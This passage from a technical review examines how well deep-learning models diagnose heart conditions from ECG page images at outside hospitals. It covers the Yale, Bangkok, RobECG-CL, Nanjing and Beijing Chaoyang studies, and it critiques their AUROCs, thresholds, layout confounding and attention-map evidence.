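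The AUROC for predicting the patient's sex was 0.78, down from 0.93 in Brazil and 0.90 on PTB-XL. With 33 men and 31 women, chance could move this figure by about 0.11 in either direction, which is barely enough to explain the fall from PTB-XL. The signs of a patient's sex are subtler than those of a bundle branch block or a fast heartbeat, so they may be the first to disappear on an unfamiliar page. If so, sex would be a useful check for developers, because every hospital records it and no cardiologist has to label it.

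The second real test used 42 web images, seven for each disorder, taken first from a teaching site and then from an image search. Some had no rhythm strip and some had several. The weighted AUROC was 0.93, but the AUROC for first-degree atrioventricular block was 0.81. The threshold for diagnosing this disorder is a delay of 200 milliseconds, which spans at most six pixels in the shrunken image, so a one-pixel error could change the diagnosis. However, this disorder was also the hardest of the six for the waveform model in Brazil and on PTB-XL, so resolution cannot be the only reason for the lower score.

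### Weak pumping at six outside sites

The 2023 model had larger outside tests and a target that doctors cannot read reliably from an ECG. It estimates whether the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, is below 40%. The reference was a heart ultrasound done within 15 days of the ECG. Sangha and colleagues trained the 2022 network further on drawn ECG pages from Yale's main hospital. The AUROC on new patients there was 0.91.

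They tested the finished model at six other sites. The table shows the share of cases it detected and the share of other patients it correctly cleared, all at the threshold the team had set at Yale.

| Site | ECGs (with low ejection fraction) | Images | AUROC (95% interval) | Detected | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | 879 (99) | Real | 0.902 (0.877–0.926) | 87% | 77% |
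| Yale outpatient clinics | 147 (27) | Real | 0.946 (0.910–0.982) | 100% | 56% |
| Lake Regional, Missouri | 100 (43) | Real | 0.901 (0.843–0.959) | 98% | 37% |
| Memorial Hermann, Houston | 50 (11) | Real | 0.918 (0.790–1.000) | 91% | 59% |
| Methodist clinic, San Antonio | 50 (11) | Real | 0.902 (0.816–0.989) | 100% | 67% |
| ELSA-Brasil, a study of Brazilian adults | 2,577 (30) | Not stated | 0.949 (0.915–0.983) | 70% | 98% |

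"Real" images here are those that came from the clinics, not from plotting software. The main article calls them "non-synthetic" but does not specify how many were paper scans, photographs or files exported from a computer. Exported pages are undamaged, so the table is evidence about unfamiliar layouts and print settings more than about damaged paper. The main article does not state where the ELSA-Brasil images came from.

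The Cedars-Sinai test is the strongest of these. It included consecutive outpatients, which avoids selecting easy cases, and the developers had no access to the ECGs. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of the internal test's. The two Texas sites provide little evidence, with 11 cases each, and the Yale clinics are less independent because they belong to the health system that supplied the training data.

The AUROCs are similar across hospitals, but the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears varies widely. Lake Regional in Missouri and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles both have an AUROC of 0.90, yet the model cleared 77% of these patients at Cedars-Sinai and only 37% at Lake Regional. The Lake Regional patients were all in hospital, and a sicker group would have higher scores. Unfamiliar ECG images could also raise the scores. Researchers could separate the two causes by plotting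 the same patients' digital recordings in a layout used in training and comparing the scores with those from the hospital's images.

When Sangha and colleagues pooled the ECGs from all six sites, the AUROC was 0.959, higher than at any single site. As in the pooled data of Leinonen and colleagues, the site helps to predict the diagnosis. By the counts in the table, ranking patients by site alone would give an AUROC of about 0.82. The AUROCs for individual sites are therefore a better guide to what one hospital can expect.

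The study also changed the drawn pages from Yale in ways that the training had not covered. Three new layouts gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91, but they differed from the training pages only in their rhythm strips, so 12×1 and Cabrera pages remain untested. Halving or doubling the height of the traces, as some machines do for tall or small complexes, also gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91.

Some patients whom the model wrongly flagged as having a low ejection fraction developed one later. Among patients whose ejection fraction was at least 40% at the time, those the model flagged were 3.9 times as likely to develop a lower one later, and 2.3 times as likely after adjusting for age, sex and starting ejection fraction. The American College of Cardiology's *An AI Model Applied to ECG Images Can Predict HF Risk* (2025) reports a follow-up in which a Yale model of this kind identified people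 at risk of a first hospital stay for heart failure. These findings support the view that the network detects something about the heart, but they don't show how it handles new page formats.

### Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death in young adults. The Yale group trained a model to detect it on 124,553 ECGs, again drawn in four layouts. The final version, published in July 2025, had an AUROC of 0.95 on new Yale patients, 0.94 on the American dataset MIMIC-IV, 0.92 at Amsterdam University Medical Center and 0.91 on UK Biobank.

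These external tests appear to have used new patients but not page images produced by other hospitals. *Identification of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy on Electrocardiographic Images with Deep Learning*, a 2023 preprint by Sangha, Dhingra and colleagues, describes drawing images from signals and does not mention scans. UK Biobank and MIMIC-IV both supply digital recordings, so the team could have drawn those images with its own software. The origin of the Amsterdam images is less certain.

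In the preprint's UK Biobank test, only 18 of the 32,885 ECGs came from people with a diagnosis code for the disease. The AUROC was 0.94, but at the threshold from Yale the model detected 11 of the 18 (61%), compared with 91% of cases at Yale. Some of the apparent false positives may be missed diagnoses. Among people without the code, 11.6% of those the model flagged had an enlarged left ventricle on a heart scan, compared with 1.0% of those it did not flag.

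### Two ECG machines in Bangkok

A hospital's ECG format can also change when it replaces its machines. Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok had ECG PDFs without a grid from an older GE machine and PDFs with a grid from a newer Philips machine. In *Myocardial scar and left ventricular ejection fraction classification for electrocardiography image*, Boribalburephan, Treewaree and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect scars in the heart muscle and an ejection fraction below 50%, using a same-day MRI scan as the reference.

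They trained their network on both formats and tested it on each separately. The AUROC for scars was 0.838 on 895 old-format ECGs and 0.811 on 1,264 new-format ones. For low ejection fraction, it was 0.939 on the old format and 0.931 on the new. The differences are small, but the two test sets contain different patients, so the study did not measure the effect of format alone.

Before the network received either format, software also removed the grid and rearranged the leads into one common order, and a person had to enter the position of each lead and adjust the number of heartbeats. A hospital with only a few known formats may find this easier than Yale's strategy of training on many layouts. For an archive with unknown formats, the manual work would soon become a burden.

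Boribalburephan and colleagues also trained networks on images and on signals recovered from those images, using only the old format, and tested them on the new one. The signal network's performance dropped more, and the researchers suggest that image networks may adapt better to unseen formats.

Their signal network had several disadvantages, however. Their digitiser averaged the height of the trace in each column, as that of Krones and colleagues did, so it may also have missed peaks. The network received only two seconds of each lead, processed the twelve leads separately with the same filters, and then averaged the results, which discards which lead is which. A scar shows up in particular leads, so this design could account for much of the gap. The Boston networks of Sau and colleagues, which kept the leads distinct and trained on digitised signals, nearly matched the image model.

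### How RobECG-CL trains on damaged pages

Drawn pages are clean, but a clinic's copy may be tilted, blurred or creased. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition*, built a network called RobECG-CL to handle these defects. It first trains without diagnoses, by contrastive learning. The network turns each picture into a vector, and training moves the vectors of pictures of the same ECG closer together and those of different ECGs farther apart.

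For each PTB-XL recording, the software draws a clean page with a 3×4 or 6×2 layout, a lead II strip, and either synchronous or asynchronous columns. It then makes four damaged copies, each adding more rotation, cropping, colour change, noise, blur and wrinkles to the one before. All images are 224 × 224 pixels, even smaller than Yale's.

Let s be the similarity between the clean page's vector and another picture's, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. The main loss for each recording is

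−log( Σ exp(s/τ) over its damaged copies ÷ Σ exp(s/τ) over all other pictures in the batch )

The loss is small when the damaged copies are much more similar to the clean page than other patients' pictures are. The constant τ is 0.1, so a picture with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5.

This loss treats all the damaged copies as equally good matches, although a badly blurred page may have lost the signs of disease. Xie and colleagues therefore add a ranking penalty for pairs of copies of the same ECG:

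max(0, 0.1 − s(milder copy) + s(worse copy))²

If the milder copy has a similarity of 0.90 and the worse one 0.85, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025. If the worse one has 0.75, the gap exceeds 0.1 and there is no penalty. To identify the worse copy, the software compares edges and colours with the clean page, and it uses a pair only if both comparisons agree. The level number alone would be unreliable because each step adds a random rotation centred on zero, so a later step can straighten a crooked page.

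The ranking penalty contributes very little. The average AUROC over clean and damaged pages was 0.825 without it and 0.829 with it, in a comparison that used a single random seed. Nearly all of RobECG-CL's robustness must therefore come from training on damaged copies.

### Four levels of synthetic damage

Xie and colleagues then adapted RobECG-CL and six other image networks to two new tasks, using only 1% or 10% of the labelled training data. The tasks were to identify the patient's sex in CODE-II, a Brazilian collection, and to detect structural heart disease (faults of the heart's muscle or valves) in the EchoNext collection. Four of the other networks, MoCo, DINO, BYOL and SimCLR, use general contrastive methods, and the team pretrained them on PTB-XL pages too. PULSE and GEM are much larger networks that other groups had already trained on ECG images. The table gives the AUROC with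 1% of the labels.

| Network | Sex, clean pages | Sex, worst damage | Structural disease, clean pages | Structural disease, worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobECG-CL | 0.766 | 0.742 | 0.692 | 0.673 |
| MoCo | 0.756 | 0.639 | 0.722 | 0.600 |
| DINO | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.709 | 0.594 |
| BYOL | 0.739 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.586 |
| SimCLR | 0.723 | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.582 |
| PULSE | 0.770 | 0.695 | 0.766 | 0.677 |
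| GEM | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.759 | 0.667 |

RobECG-CL's performance hardly declines across the four levels of damage. Its AUROC for predicting sex was 0.766, 0.763, 0.758 and 0.742, while MoCo's fell from 0.740 to 0.717, 0.682 and 0.639. But RobECG-CL was pretrained on the same kinds of damage that the test applied, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the four contrastive methods it was compared with had not learned to match damaged copies with clean ones. As in Boston, training on the test format may account for most of the advantage, so the result does not establish that RobECG-CL is a better design.

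RobECG-CL's robustness came with weaker results on clean pages, where MoCo was better at detecting structural disease and, with 10% of the labels, better on both tasks. PULSE detected structural disease better than RobECG-CL at every level of damage, though by only 0.004 at the worst level.

In the same paper, RobECG-CL outperformed the waveform model ECG-FM when both had 1% of the labels. For predicting sex, RobECG-CL averaged 0.759 over clean and damaged pages, while ECG-FM scored 0.681 on digital signals. With 10% of the labels, ECG-FM did better, scoring 0.866 against 0.788 for RobECG-CL. The order also reversed for structural disease, where ECG-FM scored 0.795 and RobECG-CL 0.730 with 10% of the labels. The digital signal was therefore the better input once there were enough labels to adapt the network, which is a reason for hospitals that have kept their digital files to use them instead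 of pictures.

### Scans from Nanjing

The same paper includes a rare test on paper ECGs from a working hospital. Between March and June 2026, the First Affiliated Hospital with Nanjing Medical University used a Ricoh 8001 scanner to scan 312 ECGs in a 6×2 layout with asynchronous columns. The team cropped off the top of each page, which held the patient's details and the machine's measurements, and a senior cardiologist assigned the labels.

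Xie and colleagues retrained each network on four fifths of the scans and tested it on the rest, in five rounds, so every network could learn what Nanjing's pages look like. The experiment therefore measures how useful the pretraining was for a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans, and is not an external validation of a finished model. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 most common labels, each with at least 20 cases, and over all 37.

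| Network | 12 commonest labels | All 37 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.767 | 0.710 |
| RobECG-CL | 0.765 | 0.718 |
| DINO | 0.759 | 0.687 |
| GEM | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| BYOL | 0.731 | 0.674 |
| PULSE | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| SimCLR | 0.718 | 0.622 |

RobECG-CL led MoCo by 0.10 on the most damaged synthetic pages, but in this test the two networks tied on the common labels. RobECG-CL was 0.008 ahead on all 37 labels, but 15 of those have five cases or fewer, and some have only one, so a single ECG can noticeably change the average. Even for a label with 30 cases, an AUROC near 0.77 is uncertain by about ±0.1.

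The other networks' rankings also changed between the damaged pages and the scans. DINO was last of the seven at identifying sex on the most damaged pages but third on the scans. PULSE was first for structural disease on damaged pages but sixth for the scans' common labels. Among the five networks pretrained on PTB-XL pages, the ranking for structural disease under the worst damage matched the ranking over all 37 labels in Nanjing. The synthetic test therefore had some value, but it was a poor guide to which network a hospital should choose and how much it would gain.

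One reason may be that a scanner keeps the page flat and evenly lit, so these images probably resemble the clean synthetic pages, on which MoCo and RobECG-CL already performed similarly. RobECG-CL might still do better on creased paper or phone photographs, like those in the PhysioNet Challenge. The labels also differed between the tests. Sex and structural disease affect the ECG subtly, while most of the common Nanjing labels are visible rhythm, conduction or wave-shape findings.

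The results for individual labels show how far these networks are from clinical use. RobECG-CL's AUROC was 0.928 for complete right bundle branch block and 0.952 for left ventricular hypertrophy, but only 0.753 for atrial fibrillation and 0.581 for first-degree atrioventricular block. The heat maps are again ambiguous. They did not highlight V1 and V2 for right bundle branch block, although Xie and colleagues note that it is relatively easy to recognise in routine reading.

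The 2022 Yale model had an AUROC of 0.99 for atrial fibrillation on the Missouri pages, but it was trained on about two million drawn pages, while the Nanjing networks had only about 250 labelled scans each. We therefore can't infer much from the two results about which pages were harder. The Nanjing scans include cases of all six disorders that the Yale model detects, with 28 of atrial fibrillation and 42 of sinus bradycardia, and the model's training included 6×2 pages. The Yale group has put the model online, so it could be run unchanged on the 312 scans. This would be an external validation with more cases of most of these disorders than the Missouri test had.

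## Digitised images from Beijing Chaoyang Hospital

Zhang and colleagues trained PatchECG, the masked-training model from the seven-layout experiment, on PTB-XL. They then tested the finished model on detecting atrial fibrillation (AF) in 400 ECG images from Beijing Chaoyang Hospital. Most of the images had a 12×1 layout, and the rest were 3×4 or 6×2.

The Beijing data differ from PTB-XL in patients, ECG machines, layouts and digitisation. PatchECG's AUROC of about 0.83 on PTB-XL was an average over 23 diagnostic subclasses, so its AUROC for AF alone in Beijing is not directly comparable.

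### Digitising by hand

The images varied so much in resolution, size and layout that existing automated tools could not process them effectively. Zhang's team therefore used Paper ECG, the free program introduced in *Digitizing ECG image*. A human operator must straighten each image and enter the paper speed and voltage scale. The operator then marks each lead's trace and enters the second at which it starts, and the program traces the signal.

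With twelve leads on each page, the operators had to mark about 4,800 leads by hand. This prevented some errors that automatic digitisers make, such as attaching the wrong lead name to a trace. The test therefore does not show how PatchECG would perform on an archive of 100,000 pages, which would be too large to mark by hand.

### The scores

The table gives the results for all 400 images and for the 12×1 images alone. Recall is the share of AF images that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of non-AF images that it did not flag. The comparison models are ECGFounder and those from the PTB-XL experiment, including SimMTM with three ways of filling the gaps.

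| Model | Recall, all | Specificity, all | AUROC, all | Recall, 12×1 | Specificity, 12×1 | AUROC, 12×1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchECG | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.893 |
| ECGFounder | 0.720 | 0.530 | 0.667 | 0.860 | 0.430 | 0.703 |
| SimMTM, zeros | 0.600 | 0.395 | 0.541 | 0.525 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| SimMTM, KNN | 0.540 | 0.430 | 0.539 | – | – | – |
| SimMTM, SAITS | 0.550 | 0.430 | 0.541 | – | – | – |
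| Medformer | 0.640 | 0.335 | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.355 | 0.510 |
| TimeXer | 0.460 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.390 | 0.510 | 0.423 |

The published tables have no confidence intervals, but the Hanley–McNeil formula estimates them from the AUROC and the number of images. If A is the AUROC, m the number of AF images and n the number of non-AF images, the squared standard error is

[ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] ÷ (m × n)

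where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The cohort has 200 AF and 200 non-AF images, which gives PatchECG a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval of 0.778 ± 0.045. ECGFounder's is 0.667 ± 0.053. For the 12×1 images, the tables imply 100 with AF and 200 without, and the intervals are 0.893 ± 0.044 for PatchECG and 0.703 ± 0.065 for ECGFounder. PatchECG's lead over ECGFounder is therefore too large to be luck. The intervals assume one image per patient, and would be wider if some patients supplied several.

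PatchECG's lead over ECGFounder is harder to attribute to its handling of missing signal. The 12×1 layout leaves no gaps, so a model designed for gaps should have its smallest advantage there. But PatchECG's lead was larger on the 12×1 images (0.190) than on the whole cohort (0.111). It must have coped better with something else in these signals, perhaps the noise from digitisation.

ECGFounder's own AUROC of 0.703 is also surprisingly low. In *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024), its AUROC for AF was 0.957 on single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet competition. *FOUND-AF* (Peimankar, 2026) compared nine ECG foundation models on AF detection, with a newly trained classifier on each, and ECGFounder performed best overall. A complete 12×1 page contains far more signal than one handheld lead. The low score therefore suggests a problem with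 the digitised signals, or with how the team prepared them for this model, more than a lack of information.

The remaining models had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.61, and several were no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues write that Medformer improved notably on the complete 12×1 layout, but its AUROC was lower there (0.510) than on the whole cohort (0.605). TimeXer's AUROC on the 12×1 images was 0.423 (interval about 0.36 to 0.49), slightly worse than chance. A model that had learned to recognise AF would rarely rank AF patients below the others, even on noisy signals.

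### Thresholds from another hospital

No model in this study had its alarm threshold adjusted to the Chaoyang images. ECGFounder kept the one from its original publication.

If a new hospital's signals raise every score by the same amount, the old threshold becomes too low and the model flags more people. Recall rises and specificity falls, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients has not changed. ECGFounder's results on the 12×1 images fit this pattern, as it flagged two thirds of them although only a third showed AF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its pretraining gave it a strong tendency to detect AF. PatchECG's threshold happened to suit the cohort better, flagging 202 of the 400 images when 200 had AF.

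ECGFounder's specificity of 0.430 is therefore weak evidence against the model, because a higher threshold would have classified more patients as negative but missed some cases. The AUROC is the fairer comparison, and Zhang's team rightly uses it to argue that PatchECG's advantage does not come from the thresholds.

To recalibrate a threshold, a hospital scores some of its own labelled ECGs and picks the value that gives an acceptable specificity or recall. This takes much less work than retraining, but a small sample gives an uncertain threshold. A threshold that correctly classifies 90 of 100 non-AF images might do so for anywhere from 84% to 96% of later ones. An archive with several layouts may need a threshold for each, because layouts such as 3×4 and 12×1 can shift a model's scores by different amounts.

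Such a shift would also affect the AUROC of a mixed cohort, because it would not move all the scores together. If 3×4 pages lowered every score and 12×1 pages did not, a patient with AF on a 3×4 page could rank below a healthy patient on a 12×1 page, even if the model ranked patients perfectly within each layout.

Half of the Chaoyang images show AF, which makes the results look more useful than they would be in screening. If 50 of 1,000 patients had AF, PatchECG would flag about 38 of them and 247 of the 950 without it, given its recall of 0.750 and specificity of 0.740. That means 13% of its alarms would be correct. With the recall and specificity for the 12×1 layout, 22% would be correct.

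### Counting the images behind the 12×1 results

The following counts, used to check how AF was distributed across the layouts, are inferred from the published figures and are not stated in the study.

Accuracy, the share of all images that a model classified correctly, is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the numbers of AF and non-AF images. ECGFounder's accuracy on the 12×1 images was 0.573. If p is the share of those images with AF,

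0.573 = p × 0.860 + (1 − p) × 0.430

so p is one third. With 100 AF and 200 non-AF images, ECGFounder classified 86 + 86 = 172 of 300 correctly, or 0.573. PatchECG classified 81 + 169 = 250 correctly, or 0.833, which is its published accuracy. Precision and F1 also match for both models. No smaller number of AF images reproduces both recalls to three decimals, and a larger number at this ratio would need more than 200 non-AF images.

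The whole cohort contains only 200 non-AF images. If these are all on 12×1 pages, the other 100 images, in 3×4 and 6×2 layouts, all show AF.

The layout would then reveal much of the diagnosis. Calling every 3×4 or 6×2 page AF, without reading the traces, would be right for 300 of the 400 images, an accuracy of 0.750 compared with PatchECG's 0.745. Ranking the images by layout alone would give an AUROC of 0.75, close to PatchECG's 0.778. PatchECG did not train on these pages, so it cannot have learned that short layouts mean AF. But if something about short layouts happened to raise or lower its AF scores, it would seem better or worse at detecting AF than it is.

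The cohort had no non-AF images in the 3×4 or 6×2 layouts, so specificity and AUROC cannot be calculated for either. The overall AUROC of 0.778 compares AF images from all three layouts with non-AF images from one, rather than averaging results across the layouts.

### The same images with different results

This reading also has a problem. If the same 200 non-AF images appear in both sets of results, a model with one fixed threshold must correctly classify the same number of them in each. The table gives this number for each model, calculated from the published figures.

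| Model | Non-AF images cleared, whole cohort | Non-AF images cleared, 12×1 |
|---|---|---|
| PatchECG | 148 | 169 |
| ECGFounder | 106 | 86 |
| SimMTM, zeros | 89 | 79 |
| Medformer | 71 | 71 |
| TimeXer | 103 | 103 |

Medformer and TimeXer behave as expected, which would be a strange coincidence if the non-AF images were different. These counts include three corrections. TimeXer's specificity on the 12×1 images is published as 0.510, or 102 images, but its accuracy and F1 fit 103. Medformer's specificity for the whole cohort is published as 0.335, probably a misprint, since its accuracy, precision and F1 all require 0.355. The results for SimMTM with zeros seem to have been swapped between the whole cohort and the 12×1 images, because those listed for the whole cohort fit 100 AF and 200 non-AF images, while those listed for the 12×1 images fit 200 of each. It is unclear whether the AUROCs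 were swapped too.

PatchECG correctly classified 21 more non-AF images in the 12×1 evaluation than in the full one, while ECGFounder correctly classified 20 fewer. These results cannot both come from the same scores and threshold. Zhang and colleagues may have used different thresholds, retrained or reloaded the models, or processed the signals differently. They describe the 12×1 data as "additionally filtered", which could mean they selected these images or cleaned the signals again. If they cleaned the signals, part of the rise from 0.778 to 0.893 would come from better signals rather than a complete layout.

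Zhang's team could settle most of this by publishing the number of AF and non-AF images in each layout, the thresholds, any differences in processing between the two evaluations, and a file with each image's layout, diagnosis and score from every model. With that file, anyone could calculate the AUROC within each layout and recalibrate the thresholds.

If all the non-AF images are on 12×1 pages, the team could test the short layouts without collecting more ECGs. They could blank parts of the digitised 12×1 signals to imitate 3×4 and 6×2 pages, then score PatchECG on all three versions. Every layout would then contain the same AF and non-AF patients and keep the noise from digitising real paper ECGs.

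### Who the patients without AF may be

Zhang's team cites two earlier studies for the cohort, both by an overlapping group of researchers. The patients in both had catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF. *An artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram algorithm* (2024) used 942 scanned ECGs from 587 patients with persistent AF, recorded before the procedure. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal artificial intelligence algorithm for the prediction of left atrial low-voltage areas*, used 1,787 ECG images from 1,133 patients with AF, all recorded in normal rhythm.

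If the 400 images come from these collections, the non-AF images probably show AF patients who were in normal rhythm at the time. The label would then correctly describe the rhythm on the page, but the patients would differ from those in PTB-XL, many of whom have healthy hearts. AF patients often have enlarged or scarred atria, which can make the P waves abnormal. Tao and colleagues recorded patients with persistent AF within three days after ablation, when most would be taking drugs that affect the heart's rhythm. Non-AF images from such patients should be harder to tell from AF than healthy recordings.

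The test would also be easier because a cohort selected for normal rhythm would contain few of the irregular rhythms that doctors most often confuse with AF, such as frequent premature beats or atrial flutter. A hospital that used PatchECG on all its patients would see these rhythms regularly.

Combining two collections could also explain why layout and diagnosis seem to be correlated. If the hospital used different machines to print the ECGs for the two studies, the AF images would have their own mix of layouts. Some patients probably have more than one image, since 430 patients in the 2025 study had more than one ECG. A test set should contain one image per patient, or the analysis should group images by patient.

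### An AF score from a model without an AF label

Zhang and colleagues describe training PatchECG on PTB-XL's 23 diagnostic subclasses, but these do not include AF. AF is a separate rhythm label, which Wagner and colleagues count in 1,514 recordings.

The 23-output network has no output for AF, so the team must have obtained the AF score in some other way. The most natural way is to train a second version of PatchECG on the rhythm labels, or on AF alone. If so, the seven-layout test on PTB-XL did not cover the model used for the Chaoyang results, and that model's AUROC for AF on PTB-XL is needed to show how much performance fell at the new hospital.

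The team could also have used an existing output as a stand-in, such as a low score for "normal ECG" as a sign of AF. The test would then measure how well the model separates abnormal from normal ECGs, and any abnormality in the non-AF patients would lower the model's score. It is also unclear whether SimMTM, Medformer and TimeXer had an output trained on AF. If they didn't, scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising and PatchECG's lead over them would mean little. ECGFounder does have an AF output, so it is the only comparison model whose score is easy to interpret.

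### A check at −1.59 dB

The team compared its hand-guided signals with those from another digitiser and found an SNR of −1.59 dB, meaning the difference between the two had 144% of the energy of the signal itself. A flat line would have given 0 dB, and two unrelated signals of equal size would give −3 dB. If the team's and the other digitiser's signals were of equal size, −1.59 dB would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.28.

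One possible explanation is that the second digitiser was wrong. When the team chose to digitise by hand, it noted that automated tools could not handle the varying images. An SNR measured against another digitiser shows only that the two disagree. The team would need the original digital recordings to find out which one is at fault, and those may not exist because the ECGs in the 2025 study came from a paper-based recorder.

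A timing difference could also produce an error close to 144% without harming the diagnosis. By the formula for timing errors in the section on printed copies, a shift of 20 milliseconds produces an error with 138% of a 10 Hz wave's energy. That shift is half a millimetre on the printout, an easy mistake for an operator who marks the start of a lead by hand. A constant voltage offset of 1.2 times the signal's typical size would produce an error of 144%. Neither error matters much for diagnosing AF, which depends on the intervals between heartbeats and the absence of P waves.

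But harmless errors would not explain the other results. A small shift leaves the intervals between beats intact, so ECGFounder should still have recognised AF on complete 12×1 pages. Its score of 0.703 and the noise in the team's own examples suggest that at least some signals were badly distorted. The signals as a whole still contained enough information for PatchECG to separate most AF images from the rest, with a score of 0.893. The team could learn more by aligning the two versions of each lead before calculating the SNR, and by comparing the times of the QRS complexes, which matter most for this diagnosis. A second operator could also redigitise some pages to show how much the result depends on who marks the leads.

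### Overlapping traces and missed cases

Four example images show correct and incorrect classifications by PatchECG. In a 6×2 image correctly classified as AF, the patches that received the most attention showed the two classic waveform signs of AF, missing P waves and the small, fast, irregular ripples, called fibrillation waves, that replace them. In an image correctly classified as non-AF, the model attended to patches with unusual wave shapes in some leads.

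The missed AF image was full of noise from digitisation, and the patches the model focused on had no typical signs of AF. In the false alarm, traces from neighbouring rows had run together. The upward spike of one lead's QRS complex reached the downward part of the QRS complex in the row above, and the digitised trace jumped back and forth between them. Zhang and colleagues write that PatchECG can mistake this jitter for a shift of the ST segment. Distortion near the P wave can also look like fibrillation waves, which leads PatchECG to classify a normal rhythm as AF. They attribute these errors partly to PatchECG's training, which used only clean signals.

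False fibrillation waves directly cause false AF alarms, while a false ST shift would mainly affect the detection of infarction, which this cohort did not test. Overlap is most likely on 12×1 pages, which leave the least height for each lead, yet PatchECG's AUROC was highest on that layout. Either overlap was rare or the complete ten-second leads made up for it, since an irregular heartbeat is visible even where the wave shapes are distorted.

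Four chosen examples cannot show how common each problem is. Across the whole cohort, PatchECG missed 50 AF images and raised 52 false alarms. A cardiologist could sort these 102 errors into noise, overlap and genuine misreadings, which would show how much a better digitiser could help. The team has tried rebuilding the QRS complexes where traces overlap, but this helps only partly and is difficult to apply to such varied images. Another option is to train PatchECG on digitised pages, including overlapping ones, which worked for the waveform networks in Boston.

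### The model's attention and two cardiologists

The team also tested whether PatchECG attends to the parts of an ECG that doctors consider important. Two experienced cardiologists each marked the 20 most relevant patches in each of the same 20 Chaoyang ECGs, 10 with AF and 10 without. The team compared these with the 20 patches to which PatchECG gave the most attention.

| Comparison | Average share of the 20 patches in common |
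|---|---|
| PatchECG and doctor A | 20.5% |
| PatchECG and doctor B | 36.0% |
| Doctor A and doctor B | 41.8% |

The two doctors agreed on about 8 of the 20 patches. PatchECG agreed with doctor B on about 7 and with doctor A on about 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with the doctors almost as much as they agree with each other, but this is true only for doctor B.

How far PatchECG's agreement with the doctors exceeds chance depends on the sampling rate and the layouts of the 20 ECGs, which determine how many patches there are to choose from. Two random sets of 20 patches from a total of N share 20/N of their patches on average. At 500 values per second, a 12×1 page gives 936 patches and a chance overlap of 2%, and a 3×4 page without a rhythm strip gives 243 patches and 8%. PatchECG's agreement with both doctors would be well above that. At 100 values per second, a 12×1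 page gives 180 patches and a chance overlap of 11%, and a 3×4 page gives 54 patches and 37%, slightly more than the agreement with doctor B.

Marking patches is also an awkward way to describe the diagnosis of AF, because an irregular rhythm depends on the intervals between beats and no single patch shows it. For the non-AF images, it is unclear which patches a doctor should choose as evidence that AF is absent. This may be one reason the doctors agreed on fewer than half.

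Even perfect overlap would not prove that the model bases its diagnosis on those patches. Attention weights show where a transformer gathers information, but later steps can ignore that information or reverse its effect. PatchECG accepts recordings with missing patches, so a more direct test would be easy. The team could delete the 20 patches with the most attention, score the ECG again, and compare the change with the effect of deleting 20 random patches. If deleting the high-attention patches lowered the AF score much more, doctors could rely more on the attention maps to understand why the model raised an alarm.
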